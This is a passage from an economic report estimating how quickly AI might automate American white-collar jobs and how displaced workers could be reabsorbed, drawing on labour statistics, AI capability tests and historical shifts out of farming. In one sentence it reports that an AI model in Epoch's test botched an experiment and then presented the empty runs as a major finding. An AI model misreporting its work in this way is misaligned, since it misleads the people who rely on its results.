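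Official figures on the length of unemployment are a poor guide to how long job searches last. In October 2026 unemployed people had been searching for 27.1 weeks on average, with a median of 11.9. Both numbers describe searches still in progress, and a monthly survey catches long searches more often than short ones, because someone who looks for a year can appear in twelve surveys, while someone who looks for three weeks can appear in one at most. The median can also move in the wrong direction. It rose to a five-year high of 12.2 weeks in November, but Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, attributes this to a fall in short-term unemployment while the number of people searching for 15 weeks or longer barely changed. The figures do show that search times vary widely. In October the average chance of finding work implied a search of about four months, but about 2.0 million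 people, more than a quarter of the unemployed, had been looking for at least 27 weeks.

### When openings run short

Multiplying the monthly flow by the search time assumes that the search time stays the same however many people are looking for work. But hiring also depends on the number of openings. Employers had 7.7 million openings and made 5.4 million hires in October 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October*, 2026). That was slightly more than one opening for each of the 7.1 million unemployed. Another 6.9 million searchers would leave barely more than one opening for every two people.

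Economists describe this with a matching function, a formula for the number of hires that a given number of searchers and openings produces. Korinek and colleagues use

*H* = *χSv*/(*S*<sup>ι</sup> + *v*<sup>ι</sup>)<sup>1/ι</sup>

where *H* is hires, *S* is the number of searchers, *v* is the number of openings, *χ* is 0.76 and *ι* is 1.27. In normal times in their model, employers fill about 65 percent of openings within a month. If twice as many people apply for the same openings, employers fill about 71 percent. Hires rise by only 9 percent, and each searcher's chance of finding work falls by about 45 percent, so a four-month search becomes a search of more than seven months.

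The levels in the table therefore depend on employers creating suitable openings about as fast as people lose jobs. Suppose 0.86 million people a month lose white-collar jobs and other employers have room for only 0.3 million of them. Unemployment then grows by 0.56 million people a month, which adds almost 4 percentage points a year to the unemployment rate, until displacement slows, hiring picks up or people stop looking for work. Displacement outruns reabsorption outright in this case, whereas in the milder cases hiring keeps pace and unemployment is high but stable.

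Automation would also eliminate many of today's job openings. Openings reached 4.6 percent of all positions in October, the highest rate since May 2024, and Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that finance and professional services led the increase. A displaced bank analyst could apply for those jobs now, but could not if banks were automating analysis altogether.

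Displaced workers would also compete for openings with people already in hands-on work, as Koca (2025) points out in *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*. Some might find jobs quickly only because other applicants take longer, without lowering total unemployment. The sum also leaves out the drop in spending by unemployed people, which could reduce openings further.

People who leave the labour force lower the unemployment rate. In October, 1.56 million unemployed people stopped looking for work, compared with 1.87 million who found it. Many of those who leave come back, and 5.0 million people moved straight from outside the labour force into a job that month. But if a quarter of the 103 million left for good when they would otherwise have kept working, added unemployment in the ten-year case with eight-month searches would be about 3 points instead of 4. The participation rate would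 fall by about 9 points from its October level of 61.9 percent.

In November 2026, payrolls shrank by 6,000, yet unemployment fell to 4.0 percent because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Berger attributes much of the contradiction to monthly noise, and warns that an apparent fall of a million in the labour force over the year comes from revised population estimates. With consistent estimates, the labour force grew by 337,000.

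### How many people change their kind of work now

Displacing 0.86 million workers a month would add about half to layoffs, which were 1.6 million in September, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September as Quits Rise* (2026). But the number displaced would be about a sixth of the 5.4 million people that employers hire each month, so it looks manageable in a labour market with this much turnover.

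Losing 103 million white-collar jobs evenly over ten years would mean losing 0.83 percent of the original total each month. In Current Population Survey data for 2010–19, Korinek and colleagues find that a similar share of employed white-collar workers, 0.84 percent, became unemployed each month. Full automation over ten years would therefore only about double the normal flow into unemployment at first, though the rate would rise as the number of remaining jobs shrank.

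The difficulty is that few unemployed people switch between white-collar and other occupations when they find work. In the same data, about 22 percent of unemployed people found work each month, and only 14.3 percent of them made such a switch. Among those who had lost white-collar jobs, the share was 19 percent. It was 28 percent for sales and office workers and 10 percent for managers and professionals. Among job-finders from hands-on occupations, 11 percent took white-collar work.

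Applying those shares to people unemployed in October 2026, and assuming today's 25 percent job-finding rate for every group, gives a rough count of how many cross.

| Previous occupation | Unemployed | Find work each month | Share who cross | People who cross each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and professionals | 1.60 million | 400,000 | 10% | 40,000 |
| Sales and office workers | 1.28 million | 320,000 | 28% | 90,000 |
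| All other occupations | 3.06 million | 760,000 | 11% | 84,000 |

About 130,000 people a month therefore move from white-collar work to other work after a period of unemployment. Fully automating white-collar work would require about thirteen times as many to do so if it took five years, more than six times as many if it took ten, and more than three times as many if it took twenty. The net flow today is about 45,000 a month, because 84,000 people move the other way. That reverse flow would stop as white-collar jobs disappeared, and those people would compete for hands-on jobs too.

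On the narrow count, the problem is much smaller. Losing 32 million jobs over ten years would displace 0.27 million people a month, and many of them could move to white-collar jobs in hospitals, schools or manufacturing, as long as software didn't automate those jobs too.

The count of 130,000 is probably too low, because it misses people who change occupation without being unemployed, either by moving straight from one job to another or by spending time outside the labour force. Korinek and colleagues note that much of the past movement between occupations happened as people left and entered the labour force. The 10 percent rate could also rise, because it partly reflects what people preferred when they had a choice. A manager who can find another management job has little reason to consider nursing.

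Crossing may also become harder. Managers and professionals make up 71 percent of white-collar workers but cross least often. Very many people would also be searching at once, for jobs that other employers might not yet have created. In their more disruptive scenarios, Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that crossing is two to four times harder than it was in 2010–19. These values are assumptions because AI has not yet displaced enough workers to measure the effect.

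Total hiring is also misleading because most hires replace someone who has left, so a displaced worker who takes such a job fills a place that another applicant would have taken. Lasting reabsorption needs additional jobs, and payrolls grew by an average of only 48,000 a month in the year before October 2026. The economy could add jobs faster than that. Berger argues that the supply of workers is growing so slowly that small job gains are now enough to hold unemployment steady, and unemployment fell during the six months to November, when gains averaged 58,000 a month. Employers might create many more jobs if more people were available to fill them. How many more is the main uncertainty in the calculation, and turnover figures cannot resolve it.

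### How far attrition could go

A single firm can shrink quickly by attrition, without layoffs. American workers quit 3.4 million jobs in September 2026, or 2.1 percent of all payroll jobs. A firm that lost staff at that monthly rate and hired nobody would shrink by more than a fifth in a year, although white-collar workers probably quit less often than average.

If every white-collar employer froze hiring at once, attrition would be much slower, because most people who quit are moving to another employer and would no longer have a job to move to. Korinek and colleagues estimate from data for 2001–19 that a little over half of normal quits depend on how easy it is to find work. If the job-finding rate halved, quits would therefore fall by about 27 percent.

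In their model, white-collar employers that need fewer people first leave vacated posts empty, and lay off workers only if that isn't enough. The model counts only quits that lead to unemployment, which in normal times are 0.63 percent of white-collar staff a month. If quits continued at that pace and employers replaced nobody who left, white-collar employment would fall by about 7 percent in a year without layoffs. But just as many people would have to move, because those who quit would still need work and would find fewer white-collar jobs open to them.

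Retirement is different, because people who retire don't need another job. In October 2026, 23 percent of employed people, or 38.3 million, were 55 or older. If the share is the same in white-collar occupations, about 24 million white-collar workers are at least 55. If everyone stopped work at about 65, which is earlier than many office workers retire, and employers replaced nobody, retirement would remove the following shares of today's white-collar workforce.

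| Years of hiring freeze | White-collar workers who would retire | Share of today's jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 million | 23% |
| 20 | 44 million | 43% |
| 30 | 67 million | 65% |

Retirement alone would halve white-collar employment in about 23 years. In the ten-year case it would cover less than a quarter of the loss, leaving 79 million people to move to other work or stop working. It would cover much more of the loss in a slower transition. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, white-collar employment falls by 3.9 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, while retirements over that time would come to about 8 percent, so employers could in principle make the whole cut without layoffs. In their extreme scenario employment falls by 21.5 percent, and retirement would cover less than two-fifths of that. For retirements to replace layoffs, they would also have to occur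 in the offices where software had taken over the work, or firms would have to move staff between departments and cities to match.

Hands-on occupations will also lose workers to retirement. If they have the same age profile, employers would need to replace about 14 million workers over ten years, or nearly 120,000 a month, even if these occupations didn't grow. Those jobs would be open to displaced office workers, but young people already fill many of them.

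A hiring freeze hurts new entrants instead of current staff. To replace retirees, white-collar employers need about 200,000 people a month, mostly people leaving school or college. If a freeze left each of them looking for other work for eight months, 1.6 million more people would be unemployed, which would add just under one percentage point to the national rate. If all of them were aged 20 to 24, unemployment in that age group would rise from its October level of 7.5 percent to about 17.5 percent. Many would not be counted as unemployed, because they would stay in education or not start looking for work.

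There is an economic argument for placing the burden on new entrants. A 22-year-old who has never worked as an accountant has less to lose by becoming an electrician than a 50-year-old with decades in accounting, and has more working years left to earn back the cost of training. Entrants may therefore find other work sooner than displaced workers would, which lowers the search time in the calculation. But those who have already paid for an accounting degree would lose much of its value, and people who were never hired get no severance pay and usually can't claim unemployment insurance.

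## How quickly could AI take over white-collar work?

Whether white-collar jobs would disappear over five, ten or twenty years depends on what AI can do and how much employers use it. Korinek and colleagues' model has separate values for the share of tasks AI affects, how widely employers use it on those tasks, and how much of that use is automation. If AI can do 90 percent of an office's work, the staff use it for 30 percent of that, and 60 percent of the use is automation, then AI does about 16 percent of the work on its own. Better AI could raise the 90 percent by at most ten points, so most of the room for change is in how widely the staff use AI and how much of that use is automation.

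### What the models can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in software, that it has also timed skilled people doing. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, the horizon would reach a month of full-time work around September 2027 and a year of full-time work in the autumn of 2028.

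The doubling time seems to be the most reliable part of METR's result. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The time horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though that equals only about four months of progress at the current pace.

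Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models had passed the easier range by March 2025, so the fast doubling since then has been on harder tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, forecast in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought the forecasts for software were much too conservative.

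Few office tasks take a person more than 27 hours, so task length alone no longer protects much white-collar work from automation, though the need for judgement still protects some of it. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, probably for this reason. A computer can also easily check a payroll run, but not a decision about which supplier to trust.

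Horizons measured on test tasks may also overstate what models do in a real company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's work with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a gap that size means a delay of about a year and a half. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, so the delay may be getting longer.

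Epoch AI ran a test closer to a whole job, using its own staff's work. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research planning (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the context a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account, and made one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch's researchers graded the results against the checklist they would use for a colleague. A score of 100 percent means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

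*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. They did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. In one research task, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs came back empty. It then presented the empty runs as a major finding about those models. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

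A score of 82 percent does not mean that a model can replace 82 percent of an employee. Suppose an analyst takes ten hours to write a report, and checking and repairing a machine's draft takes four. The firm saves six hours, but it still needs an analyst who could have written the report. The machine takes over the whole task only when its draft needs no repair. Hong and colleagues expect tasks to reach that point one at a time, and one already has. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. An employer could therefore see little change for years and then, within months, stop needing people for several tasks.

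Epoch's test covers one small employer with unusually demanding work, and insurance offices may cross the threshold sooner. Evidence about most occupations is thin. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 AI benchmarks to the government's list of 18,797 job tasks and finds that they cover 924, about one in twenty. The benchmarks cover some tasks in 29 of the 36 computer and mathematical occupations, but only in 21 of 51 in office and administrative support and 6 of 22 in sales. Mercor sells data and expert work to AI developers, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but the count is easy to check.

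### How much employers use them

The Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to nearly 10 percent in the summer of 2025. Late that year the Bureau widened the question from use in producing goods or services to use in any business function, and the share rose to about 18 percent. Much of that increase came from the new wording.

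These figures give a five-person plumbing firm the same weight as a bank, and a firm counts as using AI even if only one employee uses a chatbot. Large firms use AI more than small ones, so more than 18 percent of American workers are at firms that use it, but the share of work that AI does is surely much lower. Individual use has kept growing. Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled.

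Observed exposure, a measure that Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published in March 2026, reflects actual work more closely. It combines three sources. A government database lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. An earlier rating by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scores each task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic's records show which tasks people do with Claude, its AI model.

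Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered if it is feasible in theory and turns up often enough in work-related use of Claude. They give full weight to fully automated use and half weight to augmentation, then calculate an occupation's observed exposure by averaging over its tasks, weighting each by the time it takes. Suppose the contract lawyer described earlier works 40 hours a week, and software reviews contracts on its own (12 hours), helps draft new ones (10 hours), helps look up the law (6 hours) and plays no part in the remaining 12 hours. The lawyer's observed exposure is then (12 + 5 + 3)/40, or 50 percent.

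In computer and mathematical occupations, models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but observed exposure was only 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent, and data entry workers had 67 percent. About 30 percent of all workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none. In health care, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully feasible for a language model, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it.

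The 75 percent figure counts a task as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most programmers still do it by hand, so it overstates the share of programming that AI does. The measure also leaves out rival products and uses feasibility ratings from early 2023, when models were far weaker, and both of these tend to lower the figure. It is mainly useful because Anthropic can repeat it and track the gap as it closes.

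### Electricity and computers

Earlier technologies took decades to go from first sale to everyday use. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They passed half only around 1920, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Owners had laid out their factories around a central steam engine that turned shafts and belts on every floor, and replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work, often in a new building.

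Office computers spread faster, but still took decades. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, three decades after the first commercial computers. In surveys, the share of American workers using a computer on the job rose from 25 percent in 1984 to 47 percent in 1993 and 56 percent in 2003.

| Technology | Early use | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors (share of factory power) | Under 5% in 1899 | About half by 1920 |
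| Computers (share of workers using one) | 25% in 1984 | 47% in 1993, 56% in 2003 |
| AI (share of firms using it) | 3.7% in 2023 | About 18% at the end of 2025, on a wider question |

The rows measure different things, so they are only loosely comparable. Use is also a much lower threshold than automation. A clerk who used a computer in 1993 still did a clerk's job, and most of the firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI had probably not automated a single job with it.

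### Why AI could spread faster, or slower

Employers need no new buildings and little new equipment to use AI for office work, because most white-collar workers already have a computer and an internet connection. Suppliers can improve the product for every customer overnight. AI can also work with existing office software. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as able to fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar on screen. On a test of computer use, it scored 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes a task, while an earlier OpenAI model scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. An insurer with twenty-year-old software could use a model like Astra without replacing the software first, an advantage that factory owners in 1900 didn't have.

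The cost of a given level of AI performance has also dropped, faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology, according to research summarised in Stewart's newsletter. The newsletter gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon be running, assuming they use cheap models. That is roughly twenty for every white-collar worker in the United States, but the agents would be spread across the world, and those running on cheap models are poor substitutes for accountants. Limited computing capacity could still hold back the most capable models, which cost more to run.

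Delays come more from firms than from machines. Most companies divide work among departments that rely on forms, meetings and approvals, so speeding up one step may only lengthen the queue at the next. If software takes a minute to review contracts that used to take a lawyer all morning, the deals still wait for the weekly meeting where managers approve them. Managers have to work out how to reorganize the company around fast, cheap reviews, which is the office equivalent of rebuilding the factory.

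Law and liability add to the delay. A model can draft an audit opinion, but a licensed accountant has to sign it and is legally responsible for it. Many states require a certified teacher in public-school classrooms. Even without such a rule, a bank that let a model approve loans would bear the losses, so it would want a record of reliability before replacing its loan officers. Building that record takes time even if the model is good.

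The tasks that remain can also grow. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, compares work to a sandwich whose bun (checking and supervision) grows as the meat (the core task) shrinks. If software takes over the contract lawyer's 12 hours of review but the time spent checking and signing rises from 4 hours to 8, the firm saves 8 hours instead of 12. Checking could become a bottleneck, because a person can read only so many reviews in a day. Less checking is needed as models become more reliable, just as people don't check every sum in a spreadsheet.

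### Why the layoffs did not come in 2026

The gap between what AI could do and how much it was used was wide enough in 2026 that the expected wave of layoffs did not happen. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the outlook for 2027 that Goldman Sachs economists published in mid-November. They found the layoff rate historically low. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks, the lowest in the history of the series. Employers were hiring little but also firing little. The economists expect this to last one more year, with AI displacement having a larger effect in the years after.

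Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, estimated in October that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers over the whole transition, or about 15 million people today. He found that such losses are limited while the economy grows and speed up in downturns, as past cuts in routine jobs did. The economy is forecast to grow by 2.4 percent in 2027, with no recession.

On this account, when workers are displaced depends partly on when the next recession comes, which nobody can forecast years ahead. It also suggests that displacement would be uneven. If firms keep people they could do without while business is good, the number they might cut in a recession grows each year, and those cuts would come together, just when other employers had stopped hiring.

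Sceptics think AI may not cause a wave of white-collar job losses at all. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, another computer scientist, argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology". Narayanan expects it to do for office work what cranes did for construction, where people still put up the skyscrapers. Richard Hanania, a political writer, wrote in November 2026 that global growth and interest rates look ordinary, and that it is hard to see any movement towards the 10 to 20 percent unemployment that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of in 2025. Hanania also listed reasons a manager might keep staff whose work a machine could do, including having people to boss around, someone to share the blame, and allies in office politics.

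Hanania's list is partly a joke, but most people who have worked in a large organisation will recognise it. It explains why job losses might be delayed better than why they might never happen. A manager can keep unneeded staff only as long as the firm can afford them, and a new competitor that never hired them could undercut it. In a recession, owners also start to question what each employee does. Both Goldman and the sceptics would therefore predict little disruption in 2026, so data showing this can't settle which is right. Data for 2026 are also little help in choosing between the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, since nearly all the difference between the mildest and the most extreme comes after 2027.

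### A plausible range of years

Machines could plausibly be doing more than half of today's white-collar tasks sometime between about 2031 and 2050. This range is a judgement based on adding the time employers need for adoption to the date when models become good enough.

The early end of the range is 2031, based on the fastest forecasts of AI capability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that by the end of 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress, there will be AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. The 2031 date assumes that AI this good at research could soon do most office tasks as well, and that employers would move most of those tasks to AI within four years. This is slightly later than in the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. Employers would have to adopt AI far faster than they adopted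 computers, and legislators and courts would have to let them.

The late estimate assumes that models won't match a competent employee across most office work until around 2030. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job and saw the models fail every task, but he expected them to stop failing by the end of the decade. If adoption then took about twenty years, as long as electric motors took to go from 5% to 50% of factory power, the late estimate would be 2050. Both the early and late estimates exclude white-collar tasks that require physical work. The date would be later still if models stayed poor at judgement for much longer, or if the law kept people in charge of most decisions.

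The two capability dates are three years apart, while the two adoption times differ by sixteen years. Most of the uncertainty about when AI takes over white-collar work is therefore about how employers, regulators and customers will respond, and even a perfect forecast of the technology would remove little of it.

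## How fast have Americans moved between kinds of work in the past?

If machines took over white-collar work within a decade or two, Americans would have to change occupations far faster than they ever have. The largest shift on record, out of farming, took most of a century. According to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005), agriculture employed 41 percent of the workforce in 1900 and 1.9 percent in 2000, an average fall of 3.9 percentage points per decade.

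### The speed of the large shifts

The table compares the decline in farm work with declines in other kinds of work. The manufacturing figures are payroll counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The blue-collar, secretarial and retail figures come from *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024), which traces the occupations Americans have held since 1880. Most factory workers are in blue-collar occupations, so the manufacturing and blue-collar rows overlap.

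| Kind of work | Period | Share of employment | Points lost per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 1900–1930 | 41% to 21.5% | 6.5 |
| Farming | 1930–1945 | 21.5% to 16% | 3.7 |
| Farming | 1945–1970 | 16% to 4% | 4.8 |
| Farming | 1970–2000 | 4% to 1.9% | 0.7 |
| Blue-collar occupations | 1960–2010 | about 40% to 20% | 4 |
| Manufacturing industry | 1979–2000 | 22% to 13% | 4 |
| Manufacturing industry | 2000–2010 | 13% to 9% | 4 |
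| Secretaries, typists and similar | 1990–2024 | 5.8% to 2.2% | 1.1 |
| Retail sales | 2013–2023 | 7.5% to 5.7% | 1.8 |

The two manufacturing rows show the same speed, but manufacturing's share of jobs fell mostly because other industries grew in the first period and because factories cut jobs in the second. Between 1979 and 2000, factory jobs fell by about 2 million, from 19.4 million to 17.3 million, while the rest of the economy added more than 40 million. Between 2000 and 2010, manufacturers cut 5.7 million jobs, partly because of imports, and total payroll employment fell slightly.

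Farming's share of employment also fell mainly because other work grew, even when the share was falling fastest. From 1900 to 1930, the American workforce grew from about 29 million to 49 million, while the number of farm workers fell only from about 12 million to 10.5 million. Farming's share fell by 19.5 points, and growth elsewhere would have produced about 17 of those points even if the number of farm workers hadn't fallen at all. By contrast, if all of the 5.9 million jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the economy to add by 2035 were in hands-on work and white-collar employment did not change, the white-collar share would fall by only about 2 points.

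Clerical work is the closest precedent for the automation of office jobs, and it shrank more slowly than farming or factory work. The share of jobs held by clerks who handle billing, finance and information fell from 2 percent in 1990 to 1.1 percent in 2024. Including secretaries and typists, the share fell by 4.5 percentage points over those 34 years, or 1.3 points per decade. The decline has sped up. According to Deming and colleagues, the share of jobs in office and administrative support fell by 12 percent in the decade to 2012 and by 22 percent in the next.

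While those jobs disappeared, other office jobs multiplied. Between 2013 and 2023 the economy added 4 million managers and 3.5 million business and financial operations workers, though some of the new managers were probably office supervisors with a new title. Few of these jobs probably went to former secretaries, since about two-thirds of managers and business staff have a four-year degree, compared with less than a third of sales and administrative workers. The new jobs still kept total white-collar employment growing, but full automation would remove them too.

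The next table gives the speeds that full automation would require, using the wide count of white-collar work (62.4 percent of employment) and the narrow one (about 20 percent).

| Time to full automation | Wide count, points per decade | Narrow count, points per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 62 | 20 |
| 20 years | 31 | 10 |
| 40 years | 16 | 5 |

On the wide count, even the forty-year case is about two and a half times as fast as farming's decline between 1900 and 1930, and the ten-year case is almost ten times as fast. Only the narrow count spread over forty years is within the historical range.

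The gap is smaller in proportional terms. Between 1945 and 1970, farming lost about 43 percent of its remaining share of employment each decade. At that rate, white-collar work would fall from 62 percent of employment to 36 percent in ten years. But farming was only 16 percent of the workforce when it shrank that fast, so other employers had to absorb about 5 percent of all workers per decade. They would have to absorb 27 percent if white-collar work shrank at the same rate. The proportional rate is a fair guide to how fast an occupation can shrink, but reabsorption depends on how many people the rest of the economy has to take in.

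### Occupational churn since 1880

Deming and colleagues use a measure they call churn to track shifts in employment between occupations. They sort workers into about 20 occupational groups, calculate how much each group's share of employment changed over a decade, and add up the changes, counting a fall the same as a rise. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales occupations fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment, which adds 1.7 points, and business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which adds 1.4. Because one group's loss is another's gain, each net move counts twice, so churn of 10 points means that 5 percent of employment shifted between groups.

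The mix of occupations changed fastest between 1940 and 1970. Farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points, and the share in transport fell from 15 to 8 percent as Americans switched from railways to cars, while professional, administrative, construction and repair jobs grew. The mix also changed faster from 1880 to 1900 than in any decade of the computer age. Farming's share fell by nearly 8 points, and most of the people who left had to move to a town, which the measure doesn't capture. The slowest change since 1880 came between 1990 and 2017, while public worry about automation was growing. The think tank ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017) had reached a similar conclusion with data going back to 1850, and used it to argue that the country needed more technological change.

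On this scale, fully automating white-collar work would produce about 125 points of churn, with 62 lost in offices and 62 gained elsewhere. Farming and transport together contributed about 20 points from 1940 to 1970.

Churn is a poor measure of hardship, however. Unemployment averaged under 5 percent in both the 1950s and the 1960s, while the 1930s, which had the worst unemployment in US history, are not among the decades that Deming and colleagues single out for high churn. The kinds of work people do can change greatly while employment stays nearly full, when total demand for workers is growing quickly. This is the best historical evidence for optimism about reabsorption, though it comes from a much slower shift than the one this report considers, and from decades when office work was expanding.

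Churn between 2010 and 2019 was lower than in almost any decade since the 1880s, but churn between 2010 and 2022 was higher than in any period since the 1970s, and it is slightly higher still when measured through 2024. Some of that increase comes from measuring over a longer period, because employment shares have more time to change in twelve or fourteen years than in nine. The pandemic also explains part of it. Deming and colleagues leave open whether the faster pace will last.

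They also describe changes that affect where displaced office workers could go. Employment in low-paid service work, such as cooking, cleaning, personal care and home health care, grew fast in the 1990s and 2000s, then stalled after 2010. By 2024 it was close to its level of twenty years earlier in every category except health support. Between 2016 and 2022, low-paid and middle-paid occupations each lost about 2 percentage points of their share of employment, while high-paid ones gained slightly more than 4. Science, engineering and computing jobs rose from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024. So before AI could do much office work, US employment was shifting towards the jobs that AI now threatens. Professional and managerial occupations grew from under 10 percent of jobs in 1880 to about 45 percent in 2024, and their growth fully offset the decline of blue-collar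 work after 1970.

Deming and colleagues concluded in 2024 that AI would probably change the labour market over many decades, as steam and electricity did. They based this on how slowly those technologies were adopted, so their conclusion depends on how comparable offices are to factories. The churn figures show how fast the workforce changed under the pressures of the time, not how fast it can change, because nobody in 1950, for example, was trying to move all farm workers into other jobs within ten years.

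### Young people move and older workers mostly stay

Farming shrank largely because farmers' children took other work. Economists measure this by following birth cohorts, people born in the same years, from one census to the next. For example, farming's share of working men might fall from 40 to 30 percent in ten years, while its share among men who were working at both dates falls only from 40 to 36 percent. Those men's own moves then explain 4 of the 10 points. The other 6 come from old farmers who retired and young men who never started farming.

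*Structural Transformation by Cohort* (Schoellman and Hobijn, 2017) covers 47 countries and finds that more than half of the movement between sectors happens between cohorts, meaning that younger generations work in different sectors from older ones. Among people who switch sectors, half of the movement happens by age 30 and most of it by 40. Roughly half of American workers are now past 40.

Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, studied men aged 25 to 59 in 52 countries. The share working in agriculture fell by an average of 2.1 percent (not percentage points) a year, and the arrival of new cohorts accounts for 56 percent of that decline. Some of the gap between young and old reflects age, because people find it harder to change sector as they get older. Adjusted for this, the contribution of new cohorts is 38 percent across all countries,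 but it stays at 59 percent in the nine high-income countries, which include the United States.

These estimates also show how fast people already at work have moved. In the high-income countries, farming's share of a given cohort fell by about 1.4 percent a year. If the 102 million white-collar workers left at that rate, about 1.4 million a year would move to other work or stop working in mid-career. The ten-year case would require nearly 8 million a year after subtracting retirements, more than five times as many. In the forty-year case, which is about the length of a working life, retirement could account for nearly all of the decline if almost no young people entered office jobs. In the shift out of farming, many young people kept becoming farmers for decades.

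Economists disagree about why older workers stay in their line of work. One explanation is the cost of switching, such as moving house, starting at the bottom or giving up skills that are no use elsewhere. When skills are more specific, a shift depends more on new entrants and takes longer. *Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation* (Vindas Quesada, 2019) includes work with Hobijn and Schoellman in which new cohorts enter the growing industries and the cost of switching mostly affects relative wages. On that account, older workers who stay put lose mainly through lower earnings.

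Porzio and colleagues emphasise education instead. Each generation had more schooling than the last, and schooling is worth more off the farm. A cohort with one more year of schooling had about 10 percent less farm employment than its country's trend would predict. To test whether schooling was the cause, they collected 33 compulsory-education reforms and 77 political events, such as wars and independence, that helped or disrupted schools. During Mozambique's war of independence, schooling stopped rising for children starting primary school, and as adults those children were more likely to farm than the trend implied. The same pattern holds across the other episodes, although a war can also change a generation's prospects in ways unrelated to schooling.

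In one model, rising education accounts for about 40 percent of the move out of farming if prices and wages stay fixed, but only about 20 percent once they adjust, because a shortage of farm workers raises farm pay and draws some people back.

If Porzio and colleagues are right, the history of farming is a poor guide to white-collar automation. A century of rising education prepared each generation for office work its parents hadn't done, but schooling would now prepare students for the sector that is shrinking. A student halfway through an accounting degree, for example, would need a different kind of training, such as an apprenticeship, to enter most of the growing sectors. If switching costs matter more than schooling, the age pattern from farming should carry over, with people under 30 making most of the moves and workers in their fifties bearing most of the loss.

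New firms, like new workers, help move employment between sectors. *The Role of Start-Ups in Structural Transformation* (Dent, Karahan and colleagues, 2016) found that at least half of the recent movement of US employment between sectors came from start-ups opening in different sectors from existing firms. A rapid shift into hands-on work would therefore probably need many new employers as well as many retrained people, and setting up a building firm or a care home takes time and money.

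### Job losses that come in recessions

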